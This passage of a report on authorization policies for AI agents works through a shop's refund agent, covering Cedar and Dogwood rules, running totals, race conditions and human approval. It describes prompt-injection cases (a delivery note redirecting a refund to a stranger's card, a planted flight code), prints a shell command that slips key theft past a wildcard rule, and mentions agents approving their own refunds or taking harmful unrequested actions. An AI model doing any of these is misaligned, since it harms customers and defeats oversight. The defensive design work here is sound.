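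A formal objection also follows from *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which defines a proposed action by its target and every parameter that can affect the decision. On this view, changing any of these creates a different action, so the $500 refund needs its own decision even if a $600 refund was approved.

Saha's protocol has no verdict for rewriting an action. It refuses the request with the code "bounds", and the agent can then propose $500 in a new request. Refusing seems a better default than rewriting for amounts, recipients and anything else that determines what the action does. A system that rewrites actions should at least evaluate the new action from the start and tell the agent what changed.

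### Which check comes first

The order of the checks can change the answer. In Saha's draft, the stop switch is checked before the decision point looks for a policy, and no policy may override it. An employee who discovers a wave of fraudulent refunds can therefore halt everything without first working out which rule allowed them.

The decision point must also check parameter limits before it asks for approval, so that the supervisor never sees the $600 refund. Otherwise, the supervisor might approve a refund that the system then rejects. Worse, a developer might treat the approval as an exception to the maximum, although the shop's rule allows none.

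Uchibeke's algorithm runs its checks in the same sequence. It first checks that the agent's credentials are active, that they include the capability, that a policy exists and that the agent's identity is well enough verified. It then applies the limits, and then considers approval. But as published, the approval step tests a single flag in the agent's credentials, which would send order A to a person along with order B. The reference implementation didn't yet include the approval step.

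Running totals are a less obvious case. If the agent has already refunded $900 today, refunding order B would break no parameter limit but would push the total over the daily limit. Refusing immediately saves the supervisor's time, but late in the evening it might still make sense to ask, since the total could reset before the supervisor answers and Saha requires a new evaluation after approval anyway.

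Two smaller rules in the draft close loopholes. Rehearsals must not use up any budget, because otherwise a trial run could block real refunds. Undoing an action must pass the same checks as any other action, which is sensible for refunds because undoing one could mean charging a customer's card.

### When rules disagree

Suppose order A's customer has also disputed the payment with the card company. One rule permits refunds up to $200, while another forbids refunds on disputed orders, because the customer might collect the money twice. XACML leaves it to the policy's author to choose how such results combine, and OASIS describes four standard methods:

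- Under deny-overrides, the shop refuses the refund.
- Under permit-overrides, it pays.
- Under first-applicable, the result depends on which rule the author put first.
- Only-one-applicable works on whole policies. If the two rules are in separate policies, the result is Indeterminate, and the enforcement point blocks the refund because it has no explicit Permit.

Cedar offers no such choice. A matching forbid rule always overrides any permission, so a reader can understand the rule without checking every current or future permission. AWS has proved by automated reasoning that Cedar's authorizer works this way, that it denies by default, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies the same rules to agents' requests.

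Errico settles conflicts with priority numbers instead. In the examples, a ban on emailing customer data to outsiders has priority 100 and a ban on deleting databases has priority 1,000. If the higher number wins, as these examples suggest, a permission added later at 2,000 would override both. An organization that used priorities would have to reserve the highest numbers for its absolute limits.

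A refusal by default should be easier to override than an explicit prohibition. In Errico's example, an agent may not normally delete database records, but its user has asked it to clean up some test data. The system can then allow the deletion or ask for confirmation. In Cedar, a more specific permit rule can allow an action that would otherwise be refused by default, if no forbid rule applies.

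When there are more than two outcomes, the natural approach is to let the strictest one win. This is easy with Saha's numbered tiers, but conditions don't always have a strictest member. Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts one grant of authority as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. By that rule, neither a permission for $200 to any card nor a permission for $500 to the original card is narrower than the other. If both are meant as restrictions, it is safe to apply both, which leaves $200 to the original card. For obligations, Raghav and colleagues take the union of everything the matching policies demand. This fails when the demands conflict, as when one policy requires an immediate email to the customer and another forbids contact during a dispute.

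A policy system also needs a rule for errors. If Cedar can't evaluate a policy, it skips that policy and reports the error alongside the decision. Its designers considered denying every request in which any policy failed, but rejected this because one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones could suddenly stop an entire application. However, Cedar also skips faulty prohibitions. If order A's record lacks the field for disputes, the rule against refunding disputed orders produces an error, and the ordinary $200 permission lets the refund through. A shop moving money should read the error report and refuse the request whenever a prohibition failed to evaluate.

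### When a required rule never arrives

All of this assumes that the decision point has received the right rules. Wang and colleagues at the security company Havenlon use a counterexample to show why a correct "allow" may not be enough. An action must be checked against policies from two sources. Policy A permits it and policy B denies it, but the software that gathers the policies supplies only A. The evaluator correctly answers "allow" based on A, but the action should not run because B denies it.

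In the shop, policy A might be the refund limits and policy B a fraud team's list of blocked orders. If the list fails to load, order A's refund passes even though the fraud team has blocked it. Default deny doesn't prevent this because a permission exists, and neither does letting prohibitions override permissions, because the evaluator never received the prohibition. Cedar's documentation notes that supplying every policy for every request may be too difficult or resource-intensive, so the application then has to decide which ones are relevant.

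The proposed remedy, *binding-complete admission*, adds a check between the decision and the execution. The check starts from a list of required sources that doesn't depend on what the software loaded. For each source, it confirms that the right issuer supplied the right version and that the evaluator judged the same action that is about to run. The result is "eligible", "reject" or "unresolved". A policy revoked by its issuer leads to "reject", and one whose status nobody can establish leads to "unresolved". The action doesn't run in either case, but the operator learns whether to replace a policy or repair a connection.

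The experimental support is modest. Wang and colleagues ran 72 scenarios about an amount limit through both Cedar and Open Policy Agent, another policy engine, producing 144 records. The result matched the expectation in 111 records, and in 24 more the system stopped as expected before the engine ran. But only six of the 111 ended in admission, so the test provides far more evidence about blocking bad requests than about admitting good ones. A later review found that the system could still admit an otherwise valid payment request that was missing a required field, and the separate program written to check the results made the same mistake.

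The counterexample does not depend on these results, and Wang and colleagues concede that an ordinary decision point with a trustworthy wrapper could do the same thing. For the shop, the wrapper could be a few lines of code that refuse all refunds unless the current versions of both the limits and the fraud list have loaded. Someone still has to specify that both are required. If nobody at the shop thought to include the fraud team's list, the check would pass without it and the refund would go through.

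## How does a policy limit the values in one action and the total of several?

Much of the shop's policy consists of numeric limits. The $200 and $500 thresholds are parameter limits, which are conditions on the values within one action. The $1,000 daily cap is a running limit, which is a condition on the total of several actions. A decision point can check a parameter limit by looking at a single tool call, but a running limit also requires a record of earlier calls, which is hard to keep correct.

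### A refund rule, line by line

AWS has offered rules of this kind for its agent gateway, AgentCore, since March 2026. A security team can set them without changing the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The documentation includes a refund rule in Cedar. A version for the shop would look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
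  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"(the shop's gateway)"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "support-agent"
};
```

The first part restricts the rule to logged-in callers, the refund tool and the shop's gateway. The username comes from the login token. The amount comes from `context.input`, which contains the tool call's parameters, so it is whatever number the model wrote.

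The developer lists every tool and its parameters in a manifest, which tells the gateway the type of each value. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway converts whole numbers to Long, other numbers to Decimal, text to String, and true-or-false values to Bool. Each rule has to fit these types, so a misspelt parameter or a comparison between a number and text should cause an error when someone writes the rule.

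Money amounts need a carefully chosen data type. Cedar's `<` sign works on whole numbers, and a refund of $179.99 isn't one. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, as AWS's *Limitations* notes, but its Decimal type allows four decimal places. The shop could declare the amount in cents instead, but then "500" in the rule means $5. It is worse if the rule's author writes 50000, meaning cents, and the tool works in dollars, because the limit is then $50,000 instead of $500. Saha's Agent Action Decision Protocol avoids rounding errors by requiring amounts to be text such as "12.50". AgentCore would treat that text as a String, which Cedar can't compare numerically, so a shop using both would need software to convert the amounts first.

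In one of its examples, AWS gives the requirement as "$500 or less" but writes a rule for amounts below 500, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. That mistake inconveniences a customer. A missing lower bound could do more harm, because −350 is also below 500. A negative refund would reduce a running total and, depending on how the refund tool handles it, might also charge the customer's card. The shop should require an amount above zero.

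The rule can read only the call's parameters, the caller's identity and the time of day. It can't look up what the customer paid for order A or whether a supervisor has approved order B. The `context.approved` field in the Cedar rules shown earlier wouldn't work here, because AgentCore doesn't supply it. If a developer added an "amount paid" parameter to the refund tool, the rule could compare it with the refund amount. But the model would fill in both, so an agent that had been persuaded to issue a $900 refund could enter 900 for each.

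### Where limits on text stop working

A policy can also limit text to a short list of acceptable values. The shop can require the currency to be "USD" and the refund reason to be one of five codes. Uchibeke restricts the Open Agent Passport's rules to comparing numbers and checking whether a value is in a list, without loops or outside information, so that every check is certain to finish.

Open-ended text is different. Cedar has no regular expressions, the usual notation for describing patterns in text, and offers only a wildcard that stands for any characters. Suppose the shop permits its agent's server tool to run any command that matches `cat /var/log/*`, so that the agent can read error logs. The following command also matches:

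```
cat /var/log/shop.log; cat /keys/payment-provider
```

The semicolon starts a second command, and the wildcard covers it. A prohibition has the reverse problem, because someone can usually write the same shell command in a way the rule's author didn't anticipate. Regular expressions would help a little, but they match how a command is written, while the shop cares about what the command does.

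Many users give up on limiting commands. If the Anthropic figures mentioned earlier are all shares of the same users, about 97% of users who wrote a rule allowing shell commands allowed either any command or a whole interpreter. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" limits little, because a Python program can delete files, read keys and send money. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

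Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode in which a model judge reviews actions. This mode suspends the broadest rules, those that allow arbitrary code to run, because they would let commands skip the judge. The suspended rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules still apply before the judge reviews a command.

### Where a value came from

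A value can have the right type and be within its limit but still be wrong. In the attack through order B's delivery note, the agent proposed the right order and the right amount but a stranger's card. The policy can require the card to come from a particular source, such as the shop's record of the order. A fixed list of acceptable cards wouldn't help, because each customer has a different card.

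AWS made this possible with Dogwood, an open-source language it released in August 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions about the agent's earlier actions. AgentCore's rules now use it, and existing Cedar rules work unchanged, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains. The gateway records a "request" event for each call it authorizes. If the tool succeeds, the gateway also records a "response" event with the tool's output. If the policy refuses the call or the tool fails, the gateway records an "error" event.

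AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The equivalent for the shop would be:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"(the shop's gateway)"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___look_up_order"::response{
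      eventResource: resource,
      output.order: context.input.order,
      output.card:  context.input.card
    }
};
```

The condition holds if the lookup tool returned the same order with the same card within the past hour. The stranger's card fails because it appears only in the text of the delivery note, not in the card field. Another line could require the proposed refund to equal the amount paid, which would stop the $900 refund on the $20 order but also rule out partial refunds.

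For the rule to work, the shop also has to permit the lookup, because the gateway records a refused lookup as an error and the refund would then never match. The agent has to wait for the lookup to finish before sending the refund, since a refund sent at the same time may arrive before the gateway has recorded a response.

AWS's own example is weaker than the shop's rule, which ties the card to the order. AWS's lookup tool takes a customer number and returns that customer's account. Planted text could cause the agent to look up the attacker's customer number first, and the transfer would then satisfy the rule. The rule does protect against accounts the agent made up, as AWS says, but it doesn't check that the account belongs to the right person.

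Someone has to write such a rule for every tool, which is feasible for refunds but not for an assistant that handles whatever its user asks. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that generates the rules for each task. AuthGraph gives a separate model only the user's request and the list of tools. That model lists the tools the task should need and, for each sensitive parameter, the tools whose results may supply its value. It never receives emails or web pages, so text planted there can't influence the rules. Another component records what the agent does, and a checker compares that record with the rules.

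In the main example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation and book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has added a sentence to a hotel listing that recommends flight code EVIL-123. The agent tries to book that flight, using the correct tool and a plausible code. But the rules require the flight code to come from the flight search, which returned only FL-456 and FL-789. The checker doesn't find EVIL-123 in those results, so it blocks the booking without having to work out whether the hotel listing was malicious.

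Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack scenarios. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 40% of the time without a defence and 1% with AuthGraph. Completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79% to 76%, but each task took about 4.6 seconds longer, nearly doubling the running time. When the researchers removed only the check on parameter sources, the attack success rate rose to 18%, which means that many attacks used a permitted tool with a value from the wrong source. Newer models resist planted instructions much better than GPT-4o, so the benefit would probably be smaller today.

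AuthGraph would probably accept the stranger's card number in the attack on order B. It searches the whole text of a tool's result for the value, and if it finds no exact match, it asks a model to decide. The card number is in the delivery note, which is part of the order lookup's result, an approved source. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases, in which the attacker has altered the approved source itself. Dogwood's rule handles this attack better because it compares a named field, but it needs a tool that returns the card in its own field.

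### Adding up past actions

None of these limits stops an agent from making many small payments. Uchibeke concedes that the Open Agent Passport has this weakness. It checks each call independently, so several transfers could each pass and together exceed a limit, a tactic known in banking as structuring. The sample passport contains a daily cap of $25,000, but the published algorithm compares only the call's parameters with the passport's limits and has no record of earlier payments to count toward the cap. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

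Dogwood can count events and add up their values. For a refund proposed at time *t* and a window of length *w*, the total is:

total(*t*) = the sum of the amounts in all refund requests recorded from *t* − *w* to *t*, including the current one

The shop's rule forbids the refund if total(*t*) > 1,000. AWS's example forbids a transfer once the total within five minutes *reaches* 3,000, so the third of three $1,000 transfers fails. If the shop used ≥ as AWS does, it would refuse a refund that brought the day's total to exactly $1,000, even though its policy allows that total.

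A limit on the number of actions works the same way but ignores the amounts. Another of AWS's rules refuses the fourth transfer within five minutes. The shop could use such a rule against the runaway agent described earlier, which issued a $180 refund every second. The limit on the daily total would also stop that agent, after the fifth refund, but a limit on the count would stop a rapid series of $1 refunds much sooner.

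Dogwood's window also moves with the clock, so it differs somewhat from what most people mean by a daily limit. If the agent refunds $1,000 at 3 p.m. on Monday, it can't refund anything until 3 p.m. on Tuesday. A limit that resets at midnight would let it refund $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. AWS plans to add windows tied to the calendar, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. For now, AgentCore limits windows to 24 hours, so it can't enforce Madhira's example of $50,000 in orders a week.

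### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose the agent has already refunded $600 today. A third customer paid $350 for order C, and a supervisor has approved full refunds for both B and C. The agent sends the two calls at once, and the shop's policy adds up the refunds that have been paid:

| Step | Order B | Order C | Paid today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check reads $600, adds $350 and permits the refund at $950 | | $600 |
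| 2 | | The check also reads $600, adds $350 and permits the refund at $950 | $600 |
| 3 | The refund runs | | $950 |
| 4 | | The refund runs | $1,300 |

The arithmetic in both checks is correct, but the day ends $300 over the limit. The error comes from the gap between reading the total and updating it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operation runs first. It's easy to miss in testing, since the same two refunds produce the right result when sent one after the other. Agents are more likely to cause it than a person using a refund page, because they often send several calls in parallel and a shop may run several agents.

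InfoQ describes a similar example from AWS, in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses permits all three, for a total of $6,000, because no transfer has finished and there are no responses to add. A rule that adds up requests reaches $6,000 at the third transfer and refuses it.

Counting requests also solves the shop's problem. The request for order B goes into the record as soon as the gateway permits it, so the check on order C computes a total of $1,300 and refuses the request. This works only if the engine records the first request before it evaluates the second. If two servers evaluated the requests simultaneously using separate copies of the history, the race would return, but the window for it would be milliseconds rather than the time a payment takes.

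A total of requests also includes payments that never happened. If the payment provider rejects order B's refund because of a technical fault, the $350 still counts, and a second attempt counts another $350. With $600 already refunded, the gateway would refuse the retry even though the customer has received nothing for order B. Requests are also the wrong choice for some rules, such as AWS's example of a cool-down, which forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If that rule matched requests, each transfer would match its own request and the gateway would refuse every transfer.

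Saha's remedy is to reserve the money in advance. The decision point keeps two numbers, the amount already spent, *P*, and the amount reserved for refunds that it has permitted but that haven't finished, *R*. For a proposed amount *a* and a limit *L*, it permits the refund only if

*P* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*

and then immediately increases *R* by *a*. The check and the increase must be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them. For order B, 600 + 0 + 350 is within the limit, so the decision point reserves $350. For order C, 600 + 350 + 350 is $1,300, so it refuses. When the enforcement point reports a successful refund, the amount moves from *R* to *P*. If it reports that the refund failed, the decision point can release the money and the agent can try again.

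For larger systems, Saha requires the decision point to check every budget an action draws on, such as one for card refunds and another for everything the agent gives away, before reserving money in any of them. Otherwise, an action that exceeds one budget could leave money reserved in another. A company may also run several copies of the decision point, but together they must behave like a single one that handles requests in order. For a small shop, a single database is enough. One database statement can check the limit and reserve the money together by increasing the reserved amount only if the new total is within the limit.

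Reservations create a new problem, because software that keeps asking for permission and never reports back could reserve the shop's whole budget without refunding anything. Saha's draft therefore recommends a deadline on every permit that reserves money. If no report arrives in time, the decision point logs the expiry, cancels the permit and releases the money.

This creates a smaller gap in the other direction. Suppose the enforcement point sends order B's refund to the payment provider and crashes before it can report. The customer has the $350, but after the deadline the decision point releases the reserved amount as if the refund had never been sent, and the agent can exceed the daily limit by $350. The shop should check with the payment provider whether the refund went through before it releases the reservation.

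### What the history costs

A more important limitation for the shop is that each total in AgentCore's history covers only one session, a group of calls that share an identifier. The caller supplies that identifier, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. AWS therefore advises against relying on such limits to stop a determined caller.

The shop would have this problem even without an attacker. It would naturally open a session for each customer conversation. If 50 customers each get a $180 refund on the same day, the agent pays out $9,000, yet no session's total exceeds $180. The gateway would correctly apply the $1,000 limit to each conversation, but the shop wanted it to cover the whole day.

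The shop's application could use one session for the whole day and hide the session identifier from the agent. But when an administrator adds or changes any rule that depends on history, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty record. If an administrator changed an unrelated history-based rule at noon, after the agent had refunded $900, the agent could refund another $1,000. A limit that protects money should use a ledger that covers all sessions and survives rule changes, as in Saha's design. Dogwood's totals are better suited to catching an agent that goes wrong within a single task.

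Anyone who runs Dogwood outside AgentCore also has to maintain the history. According to InfoQ, this includes providing trustworthy timestamps, proof that events are genuine, durable storage and strict separation between customers. Evaluation can slow down as the history grows. The history also contains sensitive data, so a company has to decide how long to keep it. In August, AWS released an interpreter intended only for experiments, and it has since published a separate engine for running Dogwood locally.

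The other major drawback is the loss of formal analysis. Because a plain Cedar rule depends only on the current request, software can prove statements about every possible request without trying them one by one. For instance, it could prove that the shop's rules never permit a refund above $500, or that a new version of the rules permits nothing that the old version refused. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this ability to compare policies as a reason NVIDIA chose Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions on history, and AWS told InfoQ's readers that it created a separate language for this reason.

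The shop can keep most of the benefit by separating its plain rules from those based on history. If it writes the $500 maximum as a plain Cedar prohibition, it can analyze the plain rules on their own. What it proves about the maximum still holds after it adds the daily total, because no permission can override a prohibition. A proof about a permission might not hold, since a new rule based on history could permit something that the plain rules didn't.

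*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, December 2, 2026) describes a preview of a service that finds conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. The service can send approved rules to AgentCore, but Pogorelec doesn't say whether its proofs cover conditions on history. *Tether* (2026) combines a policy engine that tracks history with machine-checked verification. That is encouraging, though proving that an engine works correctly doesn't prove that a shop has chosen the right rules.

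### How limits held up in a contest

The largest public test of such limits against human attackers is the banking contest that Uchibeke ran for the Open Agent Passport. It produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for beating the most restrictive policy. At the most permissive level, the policy allowed 581 of the 586 calls that reached it, so the 74.6% success rate mentioned earlier in effect measures how often people persuaded the model.

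The contest provides much less evidence about limits on amounts. Uchibeke writes that the policy refused transfers because the amount was too high or the recipient was not on the list. But missing capabilities, forbidden recipients and malformed calls together account for 84% of the refusals, so at most 16% were for excessive amounts.

Uchibeke's descriptions of the restrictive policy also conflict. In the one mentioned earlier, the policy blocks every transfer, while in another it allows transfers to listed recipients within a currency limit. Even if the second is right, the contest included no customers making ordinary requests, so nobody knows how many such requests the policy would have refused.

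Wang and colleagues' results show why a shop choosing between defences needs to know both how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. They also tested CaMeL, an older defence that strictly controls where data may flow, on a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks either. AuthGraph let 2% of attacks through, and the agent completed 51% of the tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 53% with no defence.

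The contest's three middle levels probably came closer to a realistic policy. Subtracting the lowest and highest levels from the totals leaves 1,940 decisions, of which the policy refused 503. Uchibeke doesn't report how many of the other 1,437 were successful attacks. The only account so far is the vendor's own, and a fuller paper and the data are due later.

Speed is less of a concern. Over 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, including about 15 to evaluate the policy but excluding network time to and from the company's servers. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, mostly because it started a new Python process each time. Both times are short compared with how long a card refund takes, but neither includes keeping a running total, which the tested version didn't do.

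## When should a person approve, and what does the approval cover?

A supervisor has to approve order B's $350 refund because it is above the shop's $200 threshold. Policies also require a person's approval when an action can't be undone, when it sends something outside the organization, or when no rule covers it.

Users ask for much the same thing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

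A value threshold is the easiest approval rule to enforce, because the software only has to compare two numbers. It doesn't help with actions that have no price, such as deleting a customer's account.

Requiring approval for anything that leaves the organization is too broad for a support agent, since every customer is outside the organization. The shop might require it only for messages to someone other than the customer on the order. People also seem to pay little attention when they approve actions that reach outside the organization. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% of developers often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review. This was the highest share for any type of action, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

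Systems differ in how they handle an action that no rule covers. Saha's design refuses it, while the permission system for consumer agents in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asks the user. In the earlier example of the missing rule for store credit, asking a supervisor would keep customers served until the developer added the rule. But it could also hide the mistake for months, because supervisors would keep approving credits and nobody would complain. Refusing the credit and alerting the developer seems better for a business, but a person using an agent at home has no developer to alert.

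These grounds can change over time. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, proposes that an agent lose autonomy quickly and regain it slowly. A single failed check raises the required oversight by one level, and the level drops again only after the agent has passed enough checks for several rounds in a row. In the shop, one wrong refund might cut the agent's own limit from $200 to $100 until it has a longer record of correct ones. But a good record on ordinary refunds is a weak reason to raise the limit, because it is poor evidence of how the agent will react to its first planted instruction.

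### Actions that nobody can undo

Saha's protocol sends a tier 1 action to a person if there is no registered way to reverse it. The draft's summary extends this rule to every irreversible action.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions is a sensible starting point, because a person's attention is most useful where a mistake would be permanent. But few actions are fully reversible. Saha notes that an attempt to reverse a transfer may come after the recipient has moved the money, that a correction can't unsend the first message, and that restoring a database can't take back data somebody has already read.

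Applied strictly, the rule would cause many interruptions. Under the shop's existing policy, the agent can pay at most four refunds a day that need approval, because five refunds above $200 would exceed the $1,000 limit. If every refund needed approval, the supervisor might have to review 50 refunds of $20 each. The agent's emails are also irreversible, so it couldn't answer a customer without permission.

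The shop therefore also has to consider the size of the harm. It can let the agent issue an irreversible $180 refund because it can afford to lose $180 now and then, and the daily limit caps the total loss from repeated mistakes. The rule makes more sense if it covers only actions that are both irreversible and expensive.

Making more actions reversible can also reduce interruptions, as Railway did when it began keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours. Yan suggests a short countdown before an action runs, during which the user can cancel it. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment provider. Cancelling a refund during that hour would be much easier than recovering the money later, but the delay helps only if somebody looks at the queue. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called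 for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

### Order B, from pending to consumed

Once a policy has sent order B to a supervisor, it also has to define what the supervisor's "yes" permits. Under Saha's protocol, the refund might go like this:

| Time | What happens | State of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent proposes a $350 refund, and the decision point creates an approval record with a deadline of 14:00 | Pending |
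| 10:20 | The supervisor approves the refund | Approved |
| 10:21 | The enforcement point submits the refund again with the approval's number, and the decision point permits it | Consumed |
| 10:25 | The agent proposes the same refund again and cites the same approval | Still consumed, so the refund needs a new approval |

If the supervisor rejects the refund at 10:20, the approval becomes "denied". If nobody answers by 14:00, it becomes "expired", and a click at 14:05 has no effect. The decision point must also reject an approval that the supervisor gave in time but nobody used before it expired.

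The approval has to cover exact values. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a $350 refund on order B and then send $500, or send the $350 to another card. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system called EffectMatch, in which each approval allows one execution and becomes invalid if the target, the value or the state of the task changes. EffectMatch also puts the content that the approver saw into a signed license, so that the later check uses the same outcome that the person approved.

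The information shown to the supervisor matters as much as the scope of the signature. Suppose the agent has followed the planted sentence in order B's delivery note and entered a stranger's card. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, "refund $350 for order B", the supervisor will probably approve it, and the system will then enforce an approval for the wrong card. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends showing the tool, the content and the recipient as a trusted monitor recorded them, without relying on the agent's description. The shop's screen should show the card from the tool call next to the card from the order record.

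An approval should also work only once, but designs differ on when it counts as used. Saha's decision point marks the approval as used when it decides the resubmitted request. *Agenra* counts it as used when the monitor sends the call to the tool, even if the tool then fails. In an example rule from AWS, only a successful transfer uses up the approval, which otherwise expires after an hour.

If the payment provider returns an error for order B, the supervisor has to approve the refund again under the first two designs, while the agent can simply retry under the AWS rule. But under the AWS rule, two copies of the refund sent at the same moment could both pass, because of the same kind of race condition as with the daily total, and the shop could pay the customer $700 on one approval. The rule also doesn't compare the transfer's amount or account with anything in the approval, so a shop that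 copied it would have to add those comparisons. It is only a teaching example and uses an account lookup in place of the approval.

The approver must be someone other than the agent, and the system must be able to tell them apart. Saha requires separate credentials for requesting decisions and granting approvals, and a record of who approved the action and when. If one token could do both, an agent that found it in a file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, could approve its own refunds.

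After a person approves the refund, the decision point has to evaluate the request again from the start, because an employee may have pressed the stop switch in the meantime or other refunds may have used up the day's limit. Freshness checks cover changes to the order itself. The resubmitted request also needs a new identifier. If the enforcement point reused the old one, the decision point would treat the request as a duplicate and keep requiring a person's approval.

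Approval deadlines protect the supervisor as well as the shop. Saha warns that an agent could overwhelm an approver with proposals, and suggests limiting how often an agent may propose actions that need approval and letting old requests expire.

### A precedent in payment law

EU payment law already requires a similar binding. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks and other payment providers to use strong authentication when customers pay electronically, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules. Because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud, the regulation requires *dynamic linking* for them, which ties the authentication to one particular payment.

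Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the provider must check that the code it accepts matches the original amount and payee. Changing either invalidates the code. If a customer authenticates a payment of €350 to a furniture shop, a criminal who intercepts the code can't use it to send €3,500 or pay someone else.

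The rule protects people making payments, so it doesn't govern the approval of order B's refund, but its design would work well there too. The shop would also tie the approval to the order number, since the same customer might have two orders at the same price.

The regulation also lets a payer authorize a batch of payments with one code, which must be specific to the total amount and the payees. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), asks whether the payer must then be made aware of every payee. A supervisor approving a batch of refunds should see every payee, because a total of $900 wouldn't show that one refund was going to a stranger's card.

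### How often people notice a dangerous command

Binding ensures that the action matches what the approver saw, but the approver may not have looked carefully. Anthropic published the largest test so far of how carefully approvers look in August 2026, when it made auto mode, which checks commands automatically, the default in Claude Code. In the older manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

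Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

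Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from these totals:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. Asking these testers to review everything the check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

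Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the group that reached 50 prompts may also have included more people who click through quickly, since they see more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

The study has other limitations. Anthropic makes the product that came out ahead. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people improve after a mistake. It also tested only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would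 have scored 100%.

These objections could change the 13.6% figure considerably, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. The automated check isn't good enough to settle the matter either. The software developer and blogger Willison points out that it would have missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

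In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. But it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve anyway, so the approval rate is hard to interpret. Better evidence of impatience is that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

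Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They evidently read the plans, but the rejection rate doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous one, since users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did.

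This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Both percentages also count only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage will look better even if it is no safer.

### What independent studies found

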